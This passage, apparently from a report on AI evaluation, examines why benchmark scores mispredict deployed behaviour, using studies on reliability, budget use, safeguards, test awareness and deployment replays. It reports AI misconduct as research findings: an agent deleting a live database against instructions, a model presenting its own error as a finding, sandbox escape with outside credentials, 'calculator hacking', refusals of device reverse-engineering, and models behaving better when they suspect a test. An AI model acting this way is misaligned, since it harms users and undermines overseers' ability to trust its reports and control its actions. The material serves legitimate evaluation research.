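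Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of how dependable an agent is, separate from how often it succeeds. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on that task. With four successes in five runs it scores 0.36, and with three in five only 0.04.

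The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
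|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied between runs for all models, and costs varied widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Broke tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with broken tools and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Recent models' confidence matched their success rate better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
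| Safety | Had a language model search the records for broken rules | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still average well. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

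An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, as does one that always succeeds. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the newer model. This may explain some of the slow progress in consistency. The finding about wording is easier to interpret, since a customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription". The researchers acknowledge other limits: they used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and they turned off the random sampling of words where a model allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

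Most of these measures concern whether a system succeeds at a task, but the safety measures also reflect what it chooses to do. A wrong refund may be an arithmetic error, but Rabanser and colleagues also mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Making the assistant better at programming would not obviously have prevented that.

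The reliability a user needs depends on whether someone checks the work. The Princeton comment suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who reviews its output, but inadequate when it works unattended.

### Passing the tests and passing review

People who review a system's work may also require more than a benchmark does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, uses faults from open-source projects and counts a repair as successful if the program then passes automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, for three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the PRs that passed the tests.

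Maintainers are somewhat inconsistent too. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this. If the accounting company's reviewers were as strict, they would accept only about 80 of its 160 successful repairs, with the same model and the same faults. METR does not conclude that the systems were unable to write acceptable code, because the systems had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

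A benchmark also leaves out the person who uses the system. Models in early 2025 already did well on software benchmarks, but AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a trial METR ran at that time. METR followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

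In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from the trial's projects to do alone. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of its changes were ready to use, often because they lacked tests or documentation. Experienced contributors know that a project requires these, but automatic tests rarely check for them.

METR began a larger trial that month. In February 2026, it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial (between 38% less and 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (between 15% less and 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by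 early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown is therefore evidence about particular tools, people and projects in early 2025, and a poor guide to later models.

Higher standards and harder tasks often come together, so their effects are difficult to separate. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that it scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark that also requires code to meet the standards of a working product. Some of the 66-point drop must come from harder problems, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

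Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work, which kept the standard close to an ordinary employer's. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

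The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't mean they were two thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a chart in Epoch AI's style, it crammed in too much information despite having many examples to follow. Both models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

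Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard in November. These results are a little less damning because removing tasks that models can already do tends to lower their measured success rate. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try.

Realistic tasks alone don't close the gap between a system's best score and its behaviour in use. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build the GDPval benchmark from real jobs. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that GDPval misses something about real work. That may be so, but companies also take time to adopt new tools, so the effects would be muted for a while even if the benchmark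 were perfect.

### Dividing a budget between problems

Most benchmarks give a system a separate budget for each task, but in deployment several tasks may share one. A company may have a fixed amount of computing to divide between tasks, or an agent may have six faults to repair by the end of the day. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model divides a shared budget by giving it six problems at once.

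The researchers built 50 such contests each for mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Every contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. The budget limits either the number of tokens a model writes or, when it works as an agent, the number of actions it takes. Because some models use far more than others, each model gets 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit.

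Each model also attempts every problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level. From these results, the researchers calculate the best way that the model could have divided its budget in the contest, given what it had already shown it could solve. They call this the oracle. The gap ratio is the share of the oracle's score that the model fails to achieve:

gap ratio = (oracle − contest) / oracle

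The oracle did better than the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, field, budget and working method, and equalled it in the other. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the oracle has advance information about which problems are worth the effort. It also benefits from luck, since it chooses the best results from only five runs at each level. A simpler comparison counts the problems each model had solved at least once when working on them separately, using no more than a sixth of the contest budget on each. By this measure, at least three of the six models, working without tools and with the larger budget, would have done better by dividing the budget equally than by dividing it as they did.

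The models tended to use their budget in the order the problems appeared. With the small budget and no tools, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of their output, where an equal share would be 17%. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. When the models worked as agents with the small budget, most missed solvable problems mainly because they had used too much of it on others. With the larger budget, they more often gave up after partial progress on a problem they had solved when it was given alone.

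GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score within two points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their gap ratios differed widely when they worked as agents on abstract puzzles with the small budget. GPT-5.5 solved 1.80 problems per contest where its oracle solved 4.92, a gap ratio of 63%. Opus 4.8 solved 3.77 where its oracle solved 3.88, a gap ratio of 3%.

That is the most extreme case, however. With the larger budget, the same two models had gap ratios of 10% and 4% on the same puzzles. Across all twelve conditions, pairs of models within three points of each other on the index differed in gap ratio by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, and pairs more than four points apart differed by 12 to 19. Closeness on the index is therefore almost useless for predicting whether two models manage a budget equally well, at least within the narrow range of ability that Wang and colleagues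 could test. The way they set the budgets may also put models that normally use few tokens at a disadvantage. For GPT-5.5 without tools, a budget of 20% of normal use, divided equally, came to only 38 tokens per mathematics problem.

Managing a budget is an ability, so this part of the gap concerns whether a model succeeds, not which action it chooses. A scaffold can supply some of that ability. When the researchers made three of the models try every problem briefly before spending more of the budget on any one, all three improved at programming, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 2.60 to 4.10 problems per contest. In the other two fields, the same rule sometimes made results worse. A quick test run shows a programmer whether a solution is close, but a quick look at a mathematics problem may reveal very little.

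### Safeguards between the model and the user

What a user gets also depends on the developer's product decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the people who made those requests did not get the model that had scored 95.5%. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the next generation, with a public model, Fable 5.2, and a twin without the same safeguards that Anthropic kept for vetted groups.

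The effect on an average can be small while the effect on one group of users is large. Suppose the strong model succeeds at 80% of requests and the weaker one at 50%, and the safeguard diverts 5% of all requests. The overall rate of success is then

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%

But a security researcher whose work triggers the safeguard 60% of the time would see a rate of 62%.

A diverted request still gets a real attempt, though one less likely to succeed, whereas a system that refuses a request makes no attempt, even if it could have done the work easily. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* that two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began in November 2026 to refuse requests from people who wanted to reverse-engineer devices they owned. Reverse-engineering a device means studying it to work out how it functions,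 which owners do to repair or unlock it. A developer can add this kind of block around a model without retraining it, which changes its deployed behaviour but not its capability.

Safeguards can also make a system behave better in use than in a test. OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other models caused misaligned outcomes, meaning results that go against what people intended, when operating a computer. To keep the comparison fair, it ran them all in a generic scaffold and switched off protections that its own products normally have, such as an automatic review of the agent's actions. Astra caused the fewest misaligned outcomes, and fewer still with the default protections on. The rate from this comparison suits someone choosing between models, but a customer of the finished product would need the rate with the protections on.

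### When a model suspects a test

Klehe and Anderson's participants worked faster while someone watched them. A language model can also detect signs of a test, such as oddly tidy files or a temptation that seems too convenient, and recent models often mention these signs in their reasoning. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own tests, this model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and the company said that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

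If a model suspects that it is being tested, this is mostly harmless when the test measures capability. Evaluators want the model to do its best, and if it solves a hard problem after noticing the test, it has still solved the problem. But if a model fails on purpose because it suspects a test, the measured maximum will be too low.

Tests of propensity are much more exposed, because evaluators want to know what the model would do if it did not think anyone was testing it. Suppose it takes a forbidden shortcut 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will observe a rate of

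0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If the system never suspects a test when it deals with real customers, the rate in deployment will be 20%, about eleven times the 1.8% measured in testing. More test cases of the same kind would only make the 1.8% estimate more precise.

The 96% doesn't show that anything like this happens with Mythos 5.2. A model can mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also suspect tests when serving real customers, and if it does so equally often there, the test result could be about right. But suspicion makes even good results hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The improvement may come from better training,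 more frequent suspicion or both, and the two percentages don't show which.

### Where scores do track usefulness

Models that score higher on benchmarks often do better at real work too, even when their benchmark scores are far from their success rates at that work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional did. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of this roughly sixfold rise in the best score comes from stronger scaffolds, so the models themselves may have improved by less.

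The same three models finish in the same order on the hardest part of FrontierCode, where Vellum reports scores of 29.3%, 13.4% and 5.7%. Fable 5 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.8 on both measures, although FrontierCode consists of programming problems and the other measure consists of freelance projects that are often visual. Three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence at best. Epoch AI's October test adds a little more evidence, because its two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were also first and second on the general index in Lee's comparison that autumn.

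R³-Bench shows how much the strength of the relationship can vary. With the larger budget and no tools, the six models' programming contest scores put them in the same order as their oracle scores, which come from the problems each had solved separately, so the rank correlation is 1. For agents with the small budget, the rank correlation in programming is only about .26, and Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth by oracle score but first in the contest. Some of the agreement in the first case may come from the budgets, since a model with a generous budget has an advantage in both scores.

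Some aspects of reliability have also improved with capability. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, and models designed to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Epoch AI has now partly automated the chart-making task that Fable 5.1 learned to do well enough, and uses this in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow, each becoming useful to hand over only when a model meets the full standard for it. If they are right, usefulness will rise in steps, and a model's score can climb for a long time before an employer notices any difference.

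## How can deployed behaviour be predicted?

The company could not have learned from any search for the accounting system's best performance that it would suppress a warning for a dozen of 200 customers. To predict that, the company would have needed to measure typical behaviour before release, under conditions like those Sackett and his co-authors described for workers.

The test inputs should look like the ones customers send, including vague reports and messy files. Nothing in the test should push the system toward one answer. An evaluator who adds "make sure you find the real cause" will probably see fewer suppressed warnings than customers will, and one who sets an obvious trap may see more. The cases should also be a random sample of the situations that will occur.

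Suppose the system suppresses the warning for 2% of detailed reports and 10% of vague ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 6%. If 90% of customers write vague reports, the rate in use will be

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of report is can correct the test result by weighting the results for each kind accordingly. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a fairly large random sample. If the true rate is 6%, a sample of 200 reports gives a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 1.5.

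### Propensity as a band

A rate measured on one mix of situations may not hold for another. Item response theory deals with this problem for abilities, but it assumes that having more of a trait never makes performance worse. That assumption doesn't suit propensities, such as the tendency to suppress warnings, which can be too strong or too weak. A system that suppresses warnings too readily hides real faults, while one that never does so fills the customer's screen with useless ones, such as the tenth copy of a message they have already read.

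Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore model success as likely when a propensity lies inside a band:

*P* ∝ σ(*a*(θ − *b*_l)) · σ(*a*(*b*_u − θ))

Here θ is the system's position on a propensity scale, *b*_l and *b*_u are the lower and upper limits of the band for an item, and *a* is the slope. The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much.

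The researchers' example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. They put the limits of the band at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion.

Simply multiplying the two factors gives success rates that are too low, even for a system in the exact middle of the band. With a slope of 1, such a system would succeed only 78% of the time in this band, and 39% of the time in a band one unit wide. A narrow band should mean only that a small bias is enough to cause failure on the item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is biased towards red and has to choose the pot with more money. A slight bias makes it choose wrongly if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but only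 a strong bias does so if the blue pot holds $200. A system with no colour bias should choose correctly in both cases every time.

The full version of the model corrects for this:

*P* = σ(*a*′(θ − *b*_l)) · σ(*a*′(*b*_u − θ)) / σ(*a*′*r*)²

where *r* is half the width of the band and *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1. Dividing by σ(*a*′*r*)² makes the chance of success exactly 100% in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope, *a*′, is steeper for narrow bands and keeps the chance near 50% at the limits. In the betting example, *r* is 2 and *a*′ is about 1.65 if *a* is 1. A system at −1 then always chooses the best bet, one at 0 does so 90% of the time, one at 1 does so 54% of the time, and one at 2 only 17%.

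If an item has no upper limit, *b*_u is infinite and the second factor equals 1, which leaves σ(*a*(θ − *b*_l)), the ordinary two-parameter model of ability. In this framework, an ability is the special case in which θ cannot be too high.

Results on items with different bands can show whether a system has too much or too little of a propensity, which a single failure can't. If a system fails when the band runs from −3 to 0 and succeeds when it runs from 0 to 3, its θ is probably positive. Software estimates θ by finding the value that makes the whole pattern of results most probable. A language model, GPT-4.1, set the bands by applying written rubrics to each item. It started at 0 and moved outwards in each direction until it reached a level at which a system would no longer choose the unbiased option.

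### What the band model predicts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They wrote roughly 350 multiple-choice questions for each and kept them easy, so that a wrong answer would point to a bias rather than a lack of ability. They tested GPT-4o, o1 and ten smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families.

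The researchers induced the propensities by giving each model hidden instructions at seven strengths. For risk, these ranged from an "absolute and unconditional preference" for certainty to an equally absolute preference for the biggest possible win. The measured θ usually followed the instructed strength, with a correlation of at least .9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, however, only four of the twelve models reached that level.

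This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong bias, but weaker evidence about the subtler tendencies that models acquire in training and show in use. When the researchers gave no instructions, the band model explained little of the variation in answers about risk. Its pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit that is close to 0 when a model explains almost nothing, was .12 or less for eleven of the twelve AI models. A system with no strong bias gets most easy questions right, which may leave little variation for a propensity to explain.

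To test whether propensities improve prediction, the researchers used 360 questions from outside their own datasets, each with a passage of text. Half of the questions had an answer in the passage, and for the rest the correct response was to say that there was none. They trained assessors like those of Zhou and colleagues to predict success, first from ADeLe's 18 ratings alone and then with propensity ratings added. They scored the assessors by AUROC, the chance that an assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is .5 for random guessing. Adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from about .68 to .69, and adding the other three propensities made little further difference.

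The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none of which was designed around a propensity. When the assessor had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen in training, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by .019, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When it had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the ratings produced no significant gain. This is encouraging because evaluators need predictions about new situations, but the gain amounts to only about two more correct comparisons in every hundred.

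Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say their results show that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. But the assessors received ratings of the questions and had to learn a model's tendencies from its results on other questions. This setup does not directly test whether, for example, a θ measured on bets carries over to a different kind of risk. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when systems act over many steps, but leave this to future work.

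### Questionnaires and what agents do

All four of those datasets describe a situation and ask the model to pick an answer, but choosing a bet in a multiple-choice question is different from placing one. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that tests of this kind cannot support the broad claims people base on them. They mean any test that infers how safe or ethical a model is from its responses to short descriptions, usually of hypothetical scenarios with a few fixed answers. For example, one item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, asks the model whether, as a babysitter, it would expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

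According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, such an inference needs two assumptions. The first, *scaffold-generalization*, is that a model's answers match what it would do in real situations when run inside a scaffold. The second, *situation-generalization*, is that its behaviour in some real situations is a good enough guide to its behaviour in others. Most tests of AI systems need the second assumption. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first, which they think researchers have neglected.

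The same dilemma can be presented to a model as a questionnaire or as a situation in which it can act. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. In the other version, an agent sees a workspace containing chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file on how to update models, and a cheerful email announcing the new version. Nobody mentions copying or asks a moral question. The agent would have to notice the opportunity, work out the steps and carry them out, with each result affecting what it does next. The questionnaire also draws attention to the moral issue, a kind of prompting that a measure of typical behaviour should avoid.

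Some of the evidence they cite concerns ability. For instance, one scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a system can do, but it is only indirect evidence about what the system will do. They also cite the more relevant finding that small changes in wording often change a model's answers. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a wrong prediction of what it would do in that situation.

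The most direct evidence comes from comparing chat models with agents built on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, and Kumar and colleagues found much the same with browser agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have approved it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and accept that nobody yet knows how large the difference between chat and agent behaviour usually is.

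### A defence of questionnaires

One argument for asking models how they will behave is the evidence that they have some self-knowledge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss experiments in which a model trained on its own past answers predicted its own behaviour better than other models with the same training did. In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code could report this tendency without being trained to report it. If models have such knowledge, asking them is an easy way to get it.

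Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reply that the successful predictions were about simple matters, such as the second character of an answer. Predicting what an agent would do after fifty steps with unfamiliar tools is much harder. A short description also fits many situations in which the agent might act differently. A model that could make such a prediction might not report it honestly, because training on human approval can teach it to give answers that people like.

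But a questionnaire can be useful without accurate self-knowledge, as long as its answers correlate with behaviour. Structured interviews also rely on what people say about their own behaviour, and they top the revised ranking of hiring methods even though candidates have every reason to flatter themselves. This seems to be the best argument for questionnaires, and it means that experiments can settle the dispute. Researchers established the value of structured interviews by comparing the answers with later performance at work. Few questionnaires for AI systems have been similarly compared with the behaviour of agents.

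Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would accept a questionnaire that passed such a test. They suggest trying it on *model organisms*, systems that researchers have trained to have a known bad tendency, and checking whether it detects the tendency across a range of scaffolds and situations. They also concede that a good questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat, where the test closely resembles the use. For agents, they see no current substitute for realistic tests of the agents themselves.

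### Scoring the evaluators' predictions

Even realistic tests cover only some of the situations that will arise, so somebody has to judge how well the results apply to the rest. Chan proposes a way to test that judgement in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In a prediction evaluation, evaluators see a model's results on one set of tests and predict its results on a second set before anyone runs the second set. A judge then compares the predictions with the actual results.

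Chan describes how a regulator might do this with a developer that needs a licence to release a model. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind as the developer's own, but with more varied inputs. The developer's staff read a detailed description of the new tests in a monitored room, where they cannot run the model, and predict whether the model will succeed at each task. If they are right only about half the time, the regulator has reason to doubt their other claims about the model. It could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

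A coin toss is a low standard, because someone who always answers "yes" will beat it if the model usually succeeds. As a better comparison, Chan suggests a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but if a regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan's possible remedies are to grade the reasoning as well as the prediction, or to look for consistent overestimation across several rounds.

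The method is limited because the developer predicts the results of a second set of tests, not what happens after release. Chan reasons that a developer who cannot predict those results probably cannot predict behaviour after release either. But even a developer who predicts them correctly may be wrong about real use, because both sets of tests may differ from it in the same way. Chan also concedes that it may be simpler to run the additional tests without asking anyone to predict the results.

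### Field tests

Field testing involves the people who will use a system. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes a NIST programme that examines each application in three ways. Model testing confirms that the application can do what its developer claims, red teamers try to break its safeguards, and field testers observe people using it in a fairly ordinary way.

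The pilot had three scenarios. In the first, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing anything that happens after the episode the user had reached. Spoilers stood in for dangerous information, such as facts about biological materials, which NIST could not safely give to volunteers. In the second, the application planned meals for people with particular diets or allergies, and in the third it planned trips. After a session, the field testers filled in a questionnaire about what they had seen and what they intended to do next. Trained assessors also examined the conversation records.

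Comparing an assessor's ratings with users' questionnaire answers about what they intend to do can reveal problems that neither would show alone. If a meal plan for a user with a peanut allergy contains peanuts, the assessor will record an error. Whether the user is harmed depends on whether they notice, and their answers give some evidence of that. However, people don't always do what they intend.

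Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST (2025) concluded that the three kinds of testing can together produce expert judgements and users' impressions, which evaluators can combine into a summary of how a system performs. This shows that the procedure works, but to find out whether it predicts behaviour in use, someone would have to compare the field results with what the same applications did for their real customers.

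### Replaying real conversations

A company can test a new model on requests its customers have already made. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The researchers took a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply to replace the original. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind as their forecast for the released model. After release, they applied the same checks to its real conversations.

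Replaying real conversations nearly meets all the requirements for a measure of typical behaviour. The inputs are real, nobody has written them to produce a particular answer, and they arrive in roughly the proportions that the next model will face. They also rarely look like a test. When asked to classify records as real use or a test, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

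The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared forecasts from the replays with forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three changes of model, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because neither model produced extremist content in response to those prompts.

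The predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude forecast would probably get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. As a harder test, the researchers compared the replays for GPT-5.4, the latest of the four releases, with a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The table shows how often the replays came closer to the observed rate.

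| Replays compared with | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Previous model's rates | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the replays predicted no better than repeating the old rates. They did better where rates changed a lot, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly there, and a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. The replays are therefore more useful as a warning that something may change than as a replacement for last month's figures.

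The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and filed new ones about six weeks later, before looking at the outcomes. With the original forecasts, the advantage over Challenging Prompts could easily have been chance (*p* = .13). In the final analysis it was borderline (*p* = .047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

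### Where the forecasts went wrong

The researchers' largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the replay environment rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. The researchers estimate that if it had been a perfect copy of the real one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference in the software used to generate the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

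Agents are harder to replay. If the accounting system's new model tries to open a file that the old one never touched, the record doesn't show what would have happened, and running the unreleased model on a customer's live accounts could cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. In tests on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using its programming agent, they gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the program files from that moment, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. A model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulations therefore look realistic, at least to a language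 model, though this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

Outsiders don't have the developer's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. OpenAI notes that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may miss current failures. Still, a forecast within a factor of three is useful to a regulator who would otherwise have none.

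Replays are also poor at finding very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries, which could help here, and they suggest building the set of queries from past usage or a small trial release. But neither replays nor extrapolation can cover requests that nobody has made yet. If a new model can do a customer's whole tax return and the previous one couldn't, customers will start asking for tax returns, and last month's conversations will contain few such requests.

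Usage also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to OpenAI's hidden instructions may explain part of this. Forecasts therefore need updating after release. The accounting company could replay last month's fault reports, record how many suppressed warnings it expects, and then give the new system to 5% of its customers for two weeks. If the system suppresses far more warnings than expected, the company can find out why before releasing it to the other 95%.

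## When does seeking the best result become selective reporting?

An evaluator looking for a system's maximal performance tries many set-ups and keeps the one that works best, as does someone who cherry-picks results. The engineers at the accounting company may have tried dozens of prompts and scaffolds before they got 160 repairs out of 200, and readers can't tell how many from the 80% alone. Whether this was fair measurement or selective reporting depends on how much of the 80% came from luck and on what the engineers told their readers about the search.

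### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose the company tries ten scaffolds, each of which would repair 50% of faults in the long run. It scores each one on its own random sample of 100 faults, so every score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

50% + 1.54 × 5 points ≈ 58%

The company could announce an 8-point improvement even though all ten scaffolds are equally good. The best score would average about 63% with 100 scaffolds, and about 52% with ten scaffolds tested on 1,000 faults each. If the company runs the winner on a held-out set of faults, it should expect 50% again, because the winner scored higher only by chance.

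Real scaffolds differ in quality. Suppose their true rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score would then average about 61%, while the scaffold that earned it would have a true rate of about 55%. The search found a scaffold about 5 points better than a typical one, and luck added about 6 more points to its score. On a held-out set, that scaffold would score roughly 55%. Publishing the 61% instead of the 55% turns elicitation into selective reporting, even though the engineers did the same work and chose the same scaffold.

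A held-out set gives this protection only once. If the company is disappointed by the 55%, it may test the runner-up on the same held-out faults and report whichever scaffold did better, but it is then picking the best of several noisy scores again.

### Correcting the best of 21 models

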